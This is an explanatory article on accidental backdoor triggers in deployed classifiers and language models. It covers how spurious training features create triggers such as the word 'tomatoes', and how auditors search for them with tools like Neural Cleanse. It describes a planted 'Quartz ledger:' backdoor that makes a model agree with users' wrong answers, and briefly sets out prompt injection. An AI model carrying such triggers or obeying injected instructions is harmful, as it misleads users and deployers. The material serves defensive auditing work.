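# Auditing deployed AI models for accidental triggers that outsiders can exploit

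## What an accidental trigger is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories. A sentiment classifier, for instance, learns from thousands of labelled film reviews to label new ones positive or negative. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, downloaded a sentiment classifier from a popular public collection. It had been trained normally on clean data, and nobody had tampered with it. Yet adding the single word "tomatoes" made it misclassify 90% of the reviews in two standard test sets, one of 25,000 reviews from the film site IMDB and one of 1,066 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. One of the reviews calls its film "just gorgeous", but the classifier labels it negative when "tomatoes" is inserted after a remark about mood pieces.

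In computer security terms, this classifier has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. The feature is called the trigger, and the decision it produces, here "negative", is called the target output. Researchers first studied backdoors that an attacker plants by tampering with a model's training data or its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. "Tomatoes" has the same effect as a planted trigger, but it is an accidental trigger because nobody planted it.

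Researchers have not settled on a name for accidental triggers. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, first reported the "tomatoes" result as a "natural backdoor", and the group switched to "inherent backdoor" for the 2024 version. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which concludes a US intelligence research programme on tampered models, mostly write "natural vulnerability" for image models. They do so because "trojan", another word for a backdoor, implies that somebody put it there on purpose.

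### Measuring how well a trigger works

The usual measure of a trigger is its attack success rate, the share of tested inputs that it moves to the target output. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats that share as an estimate of the probability that an input carrying the trigger gets the target label.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier gives each review a score and calls the review positive when the score is above zero. Five positive reviews score 0.8, 1.5, 2.2, 2.7 and 4.0. Suppose also that some irrelevant word subtracts 2.9 from the score wherever it appears. With the word added, the scores become −2.1, −1.4, −0.7, −0.2 and 1.1. Four of the five reviews flip to negative, an attack success rate of 80%, and only the most enthusiastic review survives. Without the word, the classifier still gets all five right. (Real networks are messier. The effect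 of a word depends on the words around it, so researchers have to measure the rate over a whole test set.)

Two details can distort the figure. One is which inputs are counted. A negative review that stays negative after someone adds "tomatoes" doesn't show that the trigger worked, so it makes sense to count only positive reviews. Tao and colleagues write that 90% of "all the test samples" can be misclassified, but they list the direction as positive to negative, so the 90% is probably a share of the positive reviews. The other detail is the classifier's error rate without the trigger. If it already calls 6 in 100 positive reviews negative, a useless trigger will appear to succeed 6% of the time.

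Clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right, is usually given alongside the success rate. In a worked example in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small language model with a planted backdoor answers about 88% of ordinary test questions correctly, as it did before the tampering. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes a question, the model agrees with whatever wrong answer the user has suggested. Testers would have to guess that phrase to find it, and the same is true of "tomatoes".

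### The definition

Tao and colleagues set four conditions for a backdoor, planted or accidental:

- The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- The trigger pushes inputs to the target output.
- One and the same trigger does this for most of the inputs it is aimed at.
- A human who sees the altered input gives the same verdict as before.

To put this in symbols, let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input and $y$ its correct label. The trigger is a function $g$ that takes an input and returns the altered version. A loss $L$ is a number close to zero when the model confidently gives a stated label, and it grows as the model leans towards another one. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. The conditions then become

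$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big] \le \eta$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(g(x)),\,y_t)\big] \le \tau \quad \text{for inputs } x \text{ of class } y_v$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(f^{(h)}(g(x)),\,f^{(h)}(x))\big] \le \gamma$$

where $y_v$ is the victim class, $y_t$ is the target output, $f^{(h)}$ is an imaginary function that classifies as a human would, and $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small thresholds. Three lines are enough for four conditions because the middle line covers two of them. It demands that altered inputs land on the target, and since it averages over many inputs with a single $g$, it also demands that one trigger work on most of them.

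The five invented reviews show what the middle line measures. If each score is the log-odds that the review is positive, the standard cross-entropy loss for the target "negative" is $\ln(1+e^{s})$ at score $s$. Adding the word lowers the average loss from 2.39 to 0.54, and about half of the remaining loss comes from the one review that did not flip. A few inputs that do not flip can therefore keep the average loss high even when a trigger works on nearly everything else, which is one good reason to report success rates in experiments. There is no agreed success rate that separates a trigger from a mere weakness. Reese and colleagues point out that even modest rates may matter where a small loss of performance would affect how people use the model.

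Because $g$ is a function, a trigger can be a rule for changing the input as well as a fixed word or patch of pixels. Tao and colleagues found such a rule in one clean image classifier. The rule draws a different pattern in a different place on each picture of a cat, and it made the classifier label every cat picture they tested as "bird".

The human condition is the hard one to check because nobody can write down $f^{(h)}$. In practice, Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on the size of the change, such as the number of pixels altered or words added. They accept an accidental trigger if it is no larger than the planted triggers of the same type. This is a loose substitute, because adding a single "not" can reverse a review for a human reader as well as for a classifier, and it would pass any limit on word count. Some of their cases are doubtful for a similar reason. One type of trigger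 covers half of an image with half of a picture from another class, and it succeeds 99.95% of the time on average, which they call unsurprising. Another, "compelling refreshing refreshing", turns negative reviews positive, but those are words of praise, so it is somewhat reasonable for a classifier to count them. "Tomatoes" is a much clearer case because the word has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film.

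Reese and colleagues use a broader definition. They call an input feature a natural vulnerability if altering it in a specific way changes the predicted label while the true class stays the same. They do not require a particular target output, but the effect must be strong enough for someone to exploit it systematically.

Triggers also differ in which inputs they affect. A universal trigger sends inputs of every class to the target output. Tao and colleagues found one in a clean image classifier with a thousand categories. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture moved 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single category. A label-specific trigger is meant to work only on inputs from one victim class, as in the example of cats classified as birds. Auditors have more possibilities to search when looking for label-specific triggers. A model with ten classes has ten possible targets for a universal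 trigger, but ninety ordered pairs of victim and target for a label-specific one. With only two classes, as in film reviews, the two types are equivalent because each target has only one possible victim class.

### Ordinary errors, adversarial examples and prompt injections

Most classifier errors have nothing to do with triggers. A sentiment classifier may misread a sarcastic review because sarcasm is difficult, without any single word causing the error. With an accidental trigger, the error appears when one feature is present and disappears when it is removed, and the same feature produces the same error on many other inputs. Ordinary errors and triggered ones are easy to confuse from outside. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a persistent problem for the detection teams in their programme, and that many of the supposed backdoors were ordinary misclassifications.

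NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. In the classic version, an attacker computes a tiny change for one particular image, usually too faint for a human to notice, and has to compute a new one for the next image. A trigger can be reused on other inputs, and it may be visible, since the human condition requires only that people still judge the input the same way. Universal adversarial perturbations are single faint patterns that cause errors on many images, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that these resemble accidental triggers. They say such a pattern differs because it isn't designed to produce a particular output and must stay faint across the whole image.

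Prompt injection is a separate problem. Many programs give a language model a developer's instructions combined with text from elsewhere. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the outside text, such as a line in a document telling the model to ignore its task and approve the application. The attack depends on what the text means, so a paraphrase should work about as well. The word "tomatoes" contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would not catch it, and the film-review classifier does not follow instructions anyway.

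### Who can reach what

People have different kinds of access to a deployed model. The developer trains it. The deployer builds it into a product and, if it is a language model, writes its standing instructions. An auditor examines it with whatever access the developer and deployer grant. An outsider can give it inputs but cannot change its training, weights or instructions.

| Party | Can change training or weights | Can change instructions | Can supply inputs | Usual way to search for triggers |
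|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes | White-box |
| Deployer | Only if the developer releases the weights | Yes | Yes | Black-box for a hosted model, white-box for an open one |
| Auditor | No | No | Yes | Depends on the agreement |
| Outsider | No | No | Yes | Black-box, or white-box on an open model |

A searcher with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal activity, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers who know everything, including the training data, and recognizes a range of "gray-box" cases in between. Tao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the finished model and a few sample inputs but no role in its training. That attacker is gray-box by NIST's standard, though the same search would commonly be called white-box.

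Finding a trigger requires more access than using one. Tao and colleagues needed the weights and 40 sample reviews to search each sentiment model, but anyone who has heard about the trigger "tomatoes" can type it. An outsider who lacks a model's weights might still search a similar open model and hope that any trigger found there also works on the closed one.

NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only kind in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. With an accidental trigger, an attacker doesn't need to control the training data, which is the harder of the two. They only need to control the inputs, which many outsiders can do by default.

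An outsider can exploit some accidental triggers without touching the model or the image file. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so in training the classifier learns to treat a soccer field as strong evidence of a school. A military that knew this could get its base classified as a school by building a soccer field there.

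Outsiders cannot exploit every such weakness, however. In a real classifier of satellite images, the same researchers found that the error rate on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and pictures taken at other times. A base commander who can lay turf still has no control over when a satellite takes pictures.

### Why one repeatable feature matters

Suppose a spam filter wrongly lets through 5% of unwanted messages, with no pattern that anyone can use. A sender with a particular advertisement has a 1 in 20 chance of getting it through. They can reword it and try again, but a success does little to help with the next advertisement, and repeated attempts may attract attention. Now suppose that adding a certain irrelevant word gets 80% of unwanted messages through. Once one sender finds the word, they and anyone else who learns it have a 4 in 5 chance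 with each new message, without having to search again.

Ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss an accidental trigger. If a trigger word occurs in 25 of 25,000 test messages and causes an error in every one, measured accuracy drops by 0.1 percentage points.

The condition about humans also matters to the attacker. Someone who only wanted a "negative" label could write a negative review. A trigger is useful to people whose input must still serve its purpose after the model misclassifies it. An advertisement still has to sell something, and a malicious program still has to run.

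The same reasoning applies to language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue a goal someone has set. An agent reads material such as web pages, files and messages, then takes actions such as running commands or sending email. Outsiders write much of what an agent reads, so an accidental trigger in a file name or on a web page could change what the agent does.

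## How ordinary training produces triggers

Training adjusts a model's weights so that its answers on the training examples match their labels. Any feature that helps predict the labels gains influence over the output, including spurious features, which predict the right answer in the training data but have no bearing on it. The word "tomatoes" would be a spurious feature if most of the film reviews that mention it in the training data were negative, perhaps because critics bring up thrown tomatoes when they dislike a film.

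### Why a rare word can carry great weight

A naive Bayes classifier, which learns by counting words, makes the effect easy to see. For each word, it compares how often the word occurs in negative and in positive reviews. To label a new review, it adds up the evidence from all the words in it:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{neg}\mid x)}{P(\text{pos}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{neg})}{P(\text{pos})} + \sum_{w\in x}\ln\frac{P(w\mid \text{neg})}{P(w\mid \text{pos})}$$

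Here $x$ is the review and $w$ runs over its words. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and some word occurs in 40 of them, 38 negative and 2 positive. Its term in the sum is $\ln(38/2) = \ln 19$, or about 2.9. A word that occurs in 4,000 reviews, 3,800 of them negative, has the same term. A shift of 2.9 towards "negative" was enough to flip four of the five invented reviews in the previous section.

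The rare word's weight is based on much less evidence. The standard error of the log ratio is $\sqrt{1/38+1/2}\approx 0.73$, so a 95% range for the rare word runs from about 1.5 to 4.4, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 for the common word. Naive Bayes uses the middle of the range for both words, however wide the range is. Programmers usually add one to every count so that no word gets an infinite weight, but this only lowers the rare word's weight from 2.94 to 2.56.

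A neutral word would have a split as negative as 38 to 2 less than once in a billion tries, so something in the data must have caused it, such as thirty reviews of the same bad film. Rarer words can get lopsided splits by chance. A neutral word that occurs in five reviews has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing only in negative ones. If the vocabulary contains 10,000 such words, about 310 of them will appear only in negative reviews, and each gets a weight of $\ln 6$, about 1.8, even after the programmer adds one to every count. Any two of them in the same review add up to more than the 2.9 above.

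Training does little to correct these weights, because such a word is too rare to affect overall accuracy much, and its weight pushes the prediction toward the correct label in 38 of the 40 reviews that contain it.

Neural networks don't keep counts like this, and they learn words in combination. But if they pick up triggers in a similar way, two predictions follow, and researchers have tested both. Networks trained on the same data should share triggers even when their designs differ, and trigger words should appear much more often with one label than with others in the training data.

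### Networks trained on the same data share triggers

Tao and colleagues ran the sharing test on eight image classifiers that other people had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Using 100 images, they searched for triggers that worked on three of the classifiers at once, then tried them on the other five. They made four triggers, two that altered a limited number of pixels and two that altered features of the whole image, such as colour and texture. Each pair had one universal trigger and one meant only to turn dogs into cats.

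Most of these triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time on networks that were not used in the search. The universal colour-and-texture trigger did worse on three of the five, but it still flipped about half of the test set, whereas random guessing would hit the target only 10% of the time. Searching on three networks together favours triggers that exploit something the networks have in common, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for a trigger found on one network.

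Their next experiment avoids that problem. They trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training data, and searched each model separately for a pixel trigger, using the same victim class and target each time.

| Trigger found on | Success on model A | Success on model B | Success on model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model B | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Model C | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

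The triggers succeeded 81% to 96% of the time on models other than the one each was found on. Model A's trigger worked better on model C than model C's own trigger did. All three triggers were mostly blue pixels, which suggests that the three searches found the same weakness.

However, any two of these random subsets have about 80% of their images in common, so the three models saw largely the same pictures. The result shows that the weakness does not depend on a handful of particular images. Training on a new set of photographs of the same ten classes would be a stronger test of whether the dataset is to blame. Tao and colleagues only "suspect" that the networks overfit on the same low-level spurious features, and they suggest that more diverse training data might help.

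There is similar evidence for adversarial examples more generally. In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) learned a set of directions (patterns of change to an image) that cause errors in one network. On CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet image collection, they found that these directions were not specific to that network. Liu and Canu too point to the data as the underlying cause.

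### What the network's design and training settings change

A network's design still makes some difference to how well a trigger works on it. Image networks come in families that share an overall structure but vary in size. Tao and colleagues built triggers using two networks from one family, then tested them on other networks inside and outside that family. The triggers generally worked better within the family. For instance, triggers from the ResNet family did poorly on two small networks from the VGG family, though the pixel triggers kept high success rates on a larger VGG network. The pixel trigger that makes networks label dogs as cats was the least sensitive to design, and Tao and colleagues think it comes from the dataset itself.

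The families above are all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into squares and learns how they relate to each other. Tao and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and compared it with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. A dog-to-cat trigger found on the transformer worked 80.4% of the time on that model and 72.4% on ResNet-50, but triggers found on ResNet-50 rarely worked on the transformer.

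The transformer's trigger contained features of the target class, while ResNet-50's looked like random pixels. Features that occur in real pictures of cats, for example, help any network recognise cats, so it makes sense that they transfer between networks. But a trigger made of such features is less clearly spurious, so the most transferable triggers may be among the less surprising ones.

To test the training settings, Tao and colleagues retrained one ResNet-18 many times from scratch, changing a single setting each time, and tried the four triggers from their first experiment on the results. They varied six things:

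- the batch size, which is the number of images the network processes before each adjustment of its weights
- the number of passes through the data
- the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights
- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments
- the schedule by which the learning rate changes over time

Cutting the batch size from 256 to 128 or 64 lowered success rates by around 20%, but they stayed at roughly 50% or more. Switching to the Adam optimiser noticeably affected the universal pixel trigger, and changing the schedule affected the universal colour-and-texture trigger. The number of passes, the learning rate and weight decay made little difference.

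The experiment measures whether old triggers still work on a retrained network, so it doesn't test whether small batches make a network safer. A network that resists the old triggers may have picked up new ones, and finding those would take a new search on each retrained network.

### Lopsided words in code models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for the lopsided words directly. They studied language models that work with program code, on tasks such as finding code that matches a description or summarizing a function in one line. They searched one such model, CodeBERT, for triggers and got strings of about five tokens (the words or word fragments a language model reads). Joined together, the tokens form a valid name for something in a program, such as "align_FN_loads_sam_filename".

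They then went back to the training data. For each token $t$ they computed $x_t$, the share of its occurrences that fall under the target label, and compared it with the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the whole vocabulary:

$$z = \frac{x_t-\mu}{\sigma}$$

They called a token biased if $z$ was above 3. All six triggers they examined contained at least one biased token. In the example above, the biased token was "filename", with a score of 6.5, and in another trigger it was "data", with 17.8.

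To test whether the biased tokens contributed to the trigger's effect, researchers removed one token at a time and measured the effect again. In code search, an attacker wants a chosen piece of code to appear higher in the results, so the measure is the code's average position as a percentage of the list, where lower means a stronger attack. The average position was 30.99% with the full trigger and 40.86% without the biased token "filename". Removing other tokens generally changed little in either code search or the summary task. This is better evidence than the correlation alone because it shows that the biased token contributes to the effect.

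But when Chen and colleagues used the five highest-scoring tokens for each task as a trigger, the trigger worked only slightly better than five random tokens. They conclude that biased tokens have to appear in particular combinations. Another possible reason is that the score ignores how often a token occurs. A token that occurs once, under the target label, has a share of 100%, so the highest-scoring tokens may include some that rarely appeared in the training data. Either way, listing the most lopsided words in a dataset is not enough to find working triggers.

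Some of these associations also look fairly sensible. Two of the summary triggers contain "Read" and "Write", and a function with "Read" in its name often does read something. The model's mistake may be relying too heavily on the name when the rest of the code does something different.

Like Tao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found that triggers carry over between models with different designs trained on the same data, though they usually weaken. Triggers also carried over, but less well, between two copies of the same model, one trained on Python and the other on Java. That fits the idea that data matters more than design, but the two datasets partly overlap because Python and Java programmers use many of the same English words to name things in their code.

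They also varied seven training settings for CodeBERT on the task of detecting defective code. Six matched the settings in the image study, and the seventh was the length at which the model cuts off long programs. The trigger's success rate stayed around 40% throughout, and they conclude that the training procedure has minimal impact. However, every run started from the same CodeBERT model, already pretrained on a large amount of code. Some of the weakness could therefore come from pretraining, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of the new data.

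### Starting from the dataset

In all of these experiments, researchers found a trigger by searching a model and then looked for its origin. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, went in the opposite direction, from the data to the model. Their method has three steps:

1. Search ImageNet for patterns that are strongly linked to certain labels.
2. Use statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance.
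3. Add the surviving patterns to images and see how models' predictions change.

The second step is essential because ImageNet has a thousand categories. Checking 500 patterns against every category would involve 500,000 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags one in 1,000 unrelated pairs would turn up about 500 false links. These links would be coincidences, like the words that appear in five negative reviews by luck. A model might learn some of them, but they would tell an auditor little about other models or about what the images really have in common.

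Mandal and colleagues contrast their work with earlier attacks, in which the attacker used a model's responses to improve a pattern step by step. They asked whether the dataset's statistics were enough to build a pattern without a model to guide the search. This tests the data explanation more directly, since a pattern built this way cannot come from the quirks of one network.

Mandal and colleagues report that the surviving patterns change predictions predictably. The effects are more targeted than those of generic image damage, such as noise or blur, and they carry over between network designs.

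These patterns may still fall short of the triggers in the previous section. According to a summary on the document-sharing site DocShare, the effects that Mandal and colleagues measured were more false positives for the target category and a higher rank for it, "rather than consistent top-1 takeover". The target category often moves up the model's list of likely answers without reaching the top. That matters for a system that shows users its five best guesses, but it might not affect a system that acts only on the best one.

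### Fine-tuning, where one token competes with a whole review

Many developers fine-tune an existing language model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A flaw in that dataset can introduce an accidental trigger even if the original model had none.

A common and cheap way to fine-tune is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

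$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 8,192 at rank 1 and 524,288 at rank 64.

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) tested how easily such an add-on learns a spurious feature. They inserted tokens from dates, country names or the tags that format web pages into the training texts of one class only. They planted these triggers deliberately, but the triggers stand in for accidents such as leftover web formatting or a date stamp that came with one batch of data. The experiments covered five models, with 22 million to 8 billion weights, and four datasets, at LoRA ranks of 1, 16, 32 and 64. The share of that class's texts that received tokens ranged from 0% to 100%, and each altered text received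 either one token or enough to equal 5% or 10% of its length.

In the film-review version, two features now predict the label: the wording of the review and the presence of a date. In a simplified model, the score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where the wording contributes $x_1 = \pm a$ and the date $x_2 = \pm b$, with the sign depending on the class. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio $a:b$, and their contributions to the score are in the ratio $a^2:b^2$. A date signal three times as strong as the wording will supply nine tenths of the score. Nobody will notice this while the two features agree, but if someone adds a date to a review of the other class, the model will label it according to the date.

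Real fine-tuning is messier, but the outcome was similar. Sekhsaria and colleagues put a single date token in every training review of one class, fine-tuned a model at rank 64, and then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, regardless of class.

| Model | Reviews labelled class 0 | Reviews labelled class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Trained with the date in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
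| Trained with the date in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The test set has 12,500 reviews of each class. Even if all 314 holdouts in the middle row belonged to class 1, the date put at least 97.5% of that class under the wrong label. For the date in class 1, the same calculation gives at least 95.9%.

This is the most favourable case for the date becoming a trigger. Every review in one class had a date and no review in the other did, so a model could classify every training example correctly without using the review's wording. When only half of the class has a date, the model still needs the wording for the rest. But a date is still perfect evidence of the class, and its naive Bayes weight barely falls, from $\ln 12{,}501 \approx 9.4$ to $\ln 6{,}251 \approx 8.7$ with one added to each count.

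For these partial cases, Sekhsaria and colleagues mostly report a different measure. They compare accuracy on a clean test set with accuracy on one where the tokens appear in the same pattern as in training, and treat the gap as a sign of how much the model relies on them. With tokens in half of the class, they found that the effect of rank depends on how many tokens there are. In a model of 335 million weights, with one country name per text, the gap grew from 0.67 percentage points at rank 1 to 3.00 at rank 64. With country names making up 10% of each text, it shrank from 8.25 to 3.92. They conclude that a higher rank makes a model more vulnerable to a light sprinkling of tokens and more robust to a heavy one. (Single dates were an exception, with a gap that shrank slightly as the rank rose.)

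The gap is a poor measure of how well an attack would work. Suppose a model labels 84% of the affected class correctly without a date, and a date always makes it choose that class's label. Adding dates to half of that class would then fix half of its errors, or 8% of the class, which raises the average accuracy over the two classes by only 4 points. The gap can therefore be as small as 4 points even when a date completely controls the label. The same reasoning casts doubt on the claim about robustness, because a higher rank could shrink the gap just by making the model better at classifying reviews without tokens, even if the tokens remained as effective as before. Testing the claim would require adding the tokens to the other class at each rank and counting how many labels flip, as in the table above.

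Using a larger model or training for longer did not remove the problem. When dates made up 10% of the text in half of one class, a model with 24 billion weights still had a gap of 12.3 points after 7,500 training steps. In the smallest model, trained at rank 1, the gap narrowed from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. The position of the tokens in the text also made little difference.

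Sekhsaria and colleagues suggest checking a dataset for such tokens before training. They use conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the label remains given that the token is present. With two equally common labels, this ranges from 0 bits for a word that perfectly predicts the label to 1 bit for a neutral word. The word from the start of this section, which split 38 to 2, leaves about 0.29 bits, so it should stand out. In the clean datasets they examined, most words left a lot of uncertainty, which they take as a sign that single words rarely reveal the label. But they excluded words found in fewer than 50 texts, so their comparison would have missed a word that occurs in 40 reviews.

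## Searching image models for triggers

Auditors often have a finished model but no access to its training data, and images contain no words to count anyway. They can instead search the model itself by trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to look for one change that pushes many inputs to a chosen output. Researchers developed this method to catch planted triggers, and the best-known tools miss most accidental ones because they rely on assumptions about how an attacker behaves.

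### How Neural Cleanse works

Most later tools build on the method that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). Making a classifier label every picture a cat normally takes a large change to each picture, but if someone has planted a small patch that triggers the label "cat", adding the patch is enough. For each class, the method therefore looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign pictures of all other classes to that class, then checks whether any class needs an unusually small change.

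They describe a trigger with two grids the size of the picture. The mask $m$ has a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the original pixel the trigger replaces. The pattern $\delta$ holds the replacement colours. If $x$ is the original picture, the altered one is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, and one with a value of 1 takes its colour entirely from the pattern. At 0.25, the result is three quarters original and one quarter pattern. A planted patch needs only zeros and ones, but the values in between allow an optimiser to adjust the mask gradually.

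The search requires the model's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. It works like this:

1. Choose a target class $y_t$ and start with some mask and pattern.
2. Add them to the clean pictures and see how far the model $f$ is from answering $y_t$.
3. Adjust $m$ and $\delta$ to reduce $L(f(x'),\,y_t) + \lambda\,|m|$, where $L$ is the loss and $|m|$ is the sum of all the mask values.
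4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the trigger stops improving, then record $|m|$ as its size.
5. Do the same for every other class, and flag any class whose mask is unusually small.

The second term in step 3 penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the optimiser could cover each picture with a picture of the target class, which would reveal nothing about the model. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the pictures, which makes the mask sizes comparable between classes.

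To decide which masks are unusually small, they find the median mask size and measure how far each class's mask size is from it. They then take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation. A class's anomaly index is its distance divided by this result. They flag a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

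Here is the calculation for two invented models with ten classes each:

| Model | Mask sizes | Median | Scaled spread | Index of the smallest mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planted trigger | 9, 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 67, 70, 74 | 61 | 8.9 | 5.8 |
| Clean, with a small trigger for every class | 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 11.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

In the first model, the distances from the median are 52, 9, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 6, 9 and 13. Their median is 6, which becomes 8.9 after scaling. The class with the planted trigger therefore scores 52 divided by 8.9, or 5.8, which is far above the cut-off.

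The method worked well on planted triggers, the problem it was designed for. Wang and colleagues tried it on six models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3 when they contained a planted trigger, and the clean versions stayed below 2. The search does not necessarily return the planted patch, though. In one face classifier with a planted square of 576 pixels, it found a mask of size 171 that had the same effect.

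### Why the outlier test misses accidental triggers

In the second invented model, every class has a trigger about as small as the planted one in the first. The test flags none of them because it only compares the classes with each other. It can also fail when only half the classes have small triggers. For example, if the masks are 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 62, 65, 67, 70 and 74, the smallest has an index of just 0.7.

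Wang and colleagues' outlier test assumes that most classes have no trigger. This is reasonable for planted triggers, since an attacker who plants many of them is more likely to get caught. To test the assumption, they planted triggers for more and more classes in a 43-class traffic-sign classifier. Once more than eight classes had triggers, the outlier test could no longer identify them reliably. But the search still recovered the correct trigger for every affected class, so an auditor can keep the search and replace the outlier test with a fixed standard for judging each trigger.

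The outlier test sometimes also finds what may be accidental triggers. In a face classifier covering 1,283 people, with one planted trigger, it flagged 23 people besides the trigger's target. Wang and colleagues count these as false positives, but point out that these people's labels are more vulnerable than the rest and that a user would benefit from the warning.

A small mask is also weak evidence of tampering because a search aimed at a clean class may produce one. *Universal Soldier* (2023) describes a simple digit classifier in which such a search can only find the features that distinguish that digit. In larger datasets, however, including traffic signs, some natural features may be so strong that exploiting them takes a change about as small as a planted trigger.

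The formula for $x'$ also limits what the search can find. It describes fixed colours in a fixed place, but a photo filter changes each pixel according to the colour it already has, and a warp moves parts of the picture around. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, extended the formula by first converting the picture into another form, applying the mask and pattern there, and converting it back:

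$$x' = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\phi(x) + m\odot\delta\big)$$

Two neural networks learn the conversion $\phi$ and its inverse $\phi^{-1}$ during the search. On eight kinds of planted trigger, the recovered triggers succeeded 95.6% of the time on average. However, the search includes a constraint meant to exclude changes that fool the model without being specific to the planted backdoor, and those are the changes of interest to someone looking for accidental triggers.

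### A search for many kinds of trigger

Tao and colleagues do not compare classes with each other. They took planted attacks from earlier research as a list of possible weaknesses, and for each kind of attack they searched clean models for a trigger of the same form. Their search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\,y_t\big) + \lambda k\left(\frac{D\big(h(g_\theta(x)),\,h(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)^{b}\,\right]$$

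over $\theta$, the adjustable settings of the trigger function $g$. The first term is small when altered pictures reach the target class, as in Neural Cleanse. In the second, $D$ is the distance between the altered picture and the original, and $\beta$ is the largest distance allowed. The function $h$ converts both pictures into whatever terms the limit applies to, such as pixels or features. The constants $\lambda$ and $k$ set the strength of the penalty, and $b$, which is greater than 1, controls how steeply it rises.

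If $k$ is 1 and $b$ is 10, the penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ is about 0.001 at half the allowed distance, 1 at the limit, and 6.2 at 20% beyond the limit. The optimiser can therefore change the picture almost freely up to the limit, whereas the penalty in Neural Cleanse always falls as the mask gets smaller.

The trigger function comes in two forms. For changes to individual pixels, Tao and colleagues use the mask and pattern again, but both now depend on the picture. This is how they found the rule mentioned earlier that draws a different pattern on every cat. For changes to colour or texture, an encoder network turns the picture into a set of features, a small adjustable layer alters them, and a decoder network turns them back into a picture.

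They group the triggers into four classes by what the search limits. The table gives average success rates for universal triggers in 20 clean CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| What the search limits | Kinds of trigger and average success |
|---|---|
| Number of pixels changed | Fixed patch, 88.3%; patch with a varying pattern and place, 83.6%; shape fitted to each picture, 57.7%; half of another picture, 99.95% |
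| Total change over all pixels | Faint noise-like pattern, 95.5%; warping, 31.5% |
| Largest change to any one pixel | Blended-in pattern, 86.4%; imitation of a reflection in glass, 79.7%; stripes, 68.7% |
| Change in features such as colour and texture | Photo filter, 68.0%; sunrise-like style, 89.8% |

Finding most of these triggers took only 100 pictures, but finding the kinds that vary from picture to picture took thousands. Tao and colleagues then measured success on the whole test set, so the high rates do not come only from fitting the trigger to the pictures used in the search.

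Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes and reported the highest success rate for each model, so an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer may do worse. If the test set includes the 10% of pictures that already belong to the target class, leaving them out would lower the rate for warping from 31.5% to about 24%, but the rate for patches would still be 87%.

Warping is the only type of trigger that clearly failed. Its best result on any of the 20 models was 46%, and Tao and colleagues conclude that clean models do not have triggers of this kind. The search is less likely to have been too weak because, in the 2022 version of their study, they first ran it on models with planted triggers and found triggers that worked well, though some looked little like the originals. They suggest that warping fails because such twists do not occur in real pictures, which fits the evidence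 that accidental triggers come mainly from the training data.

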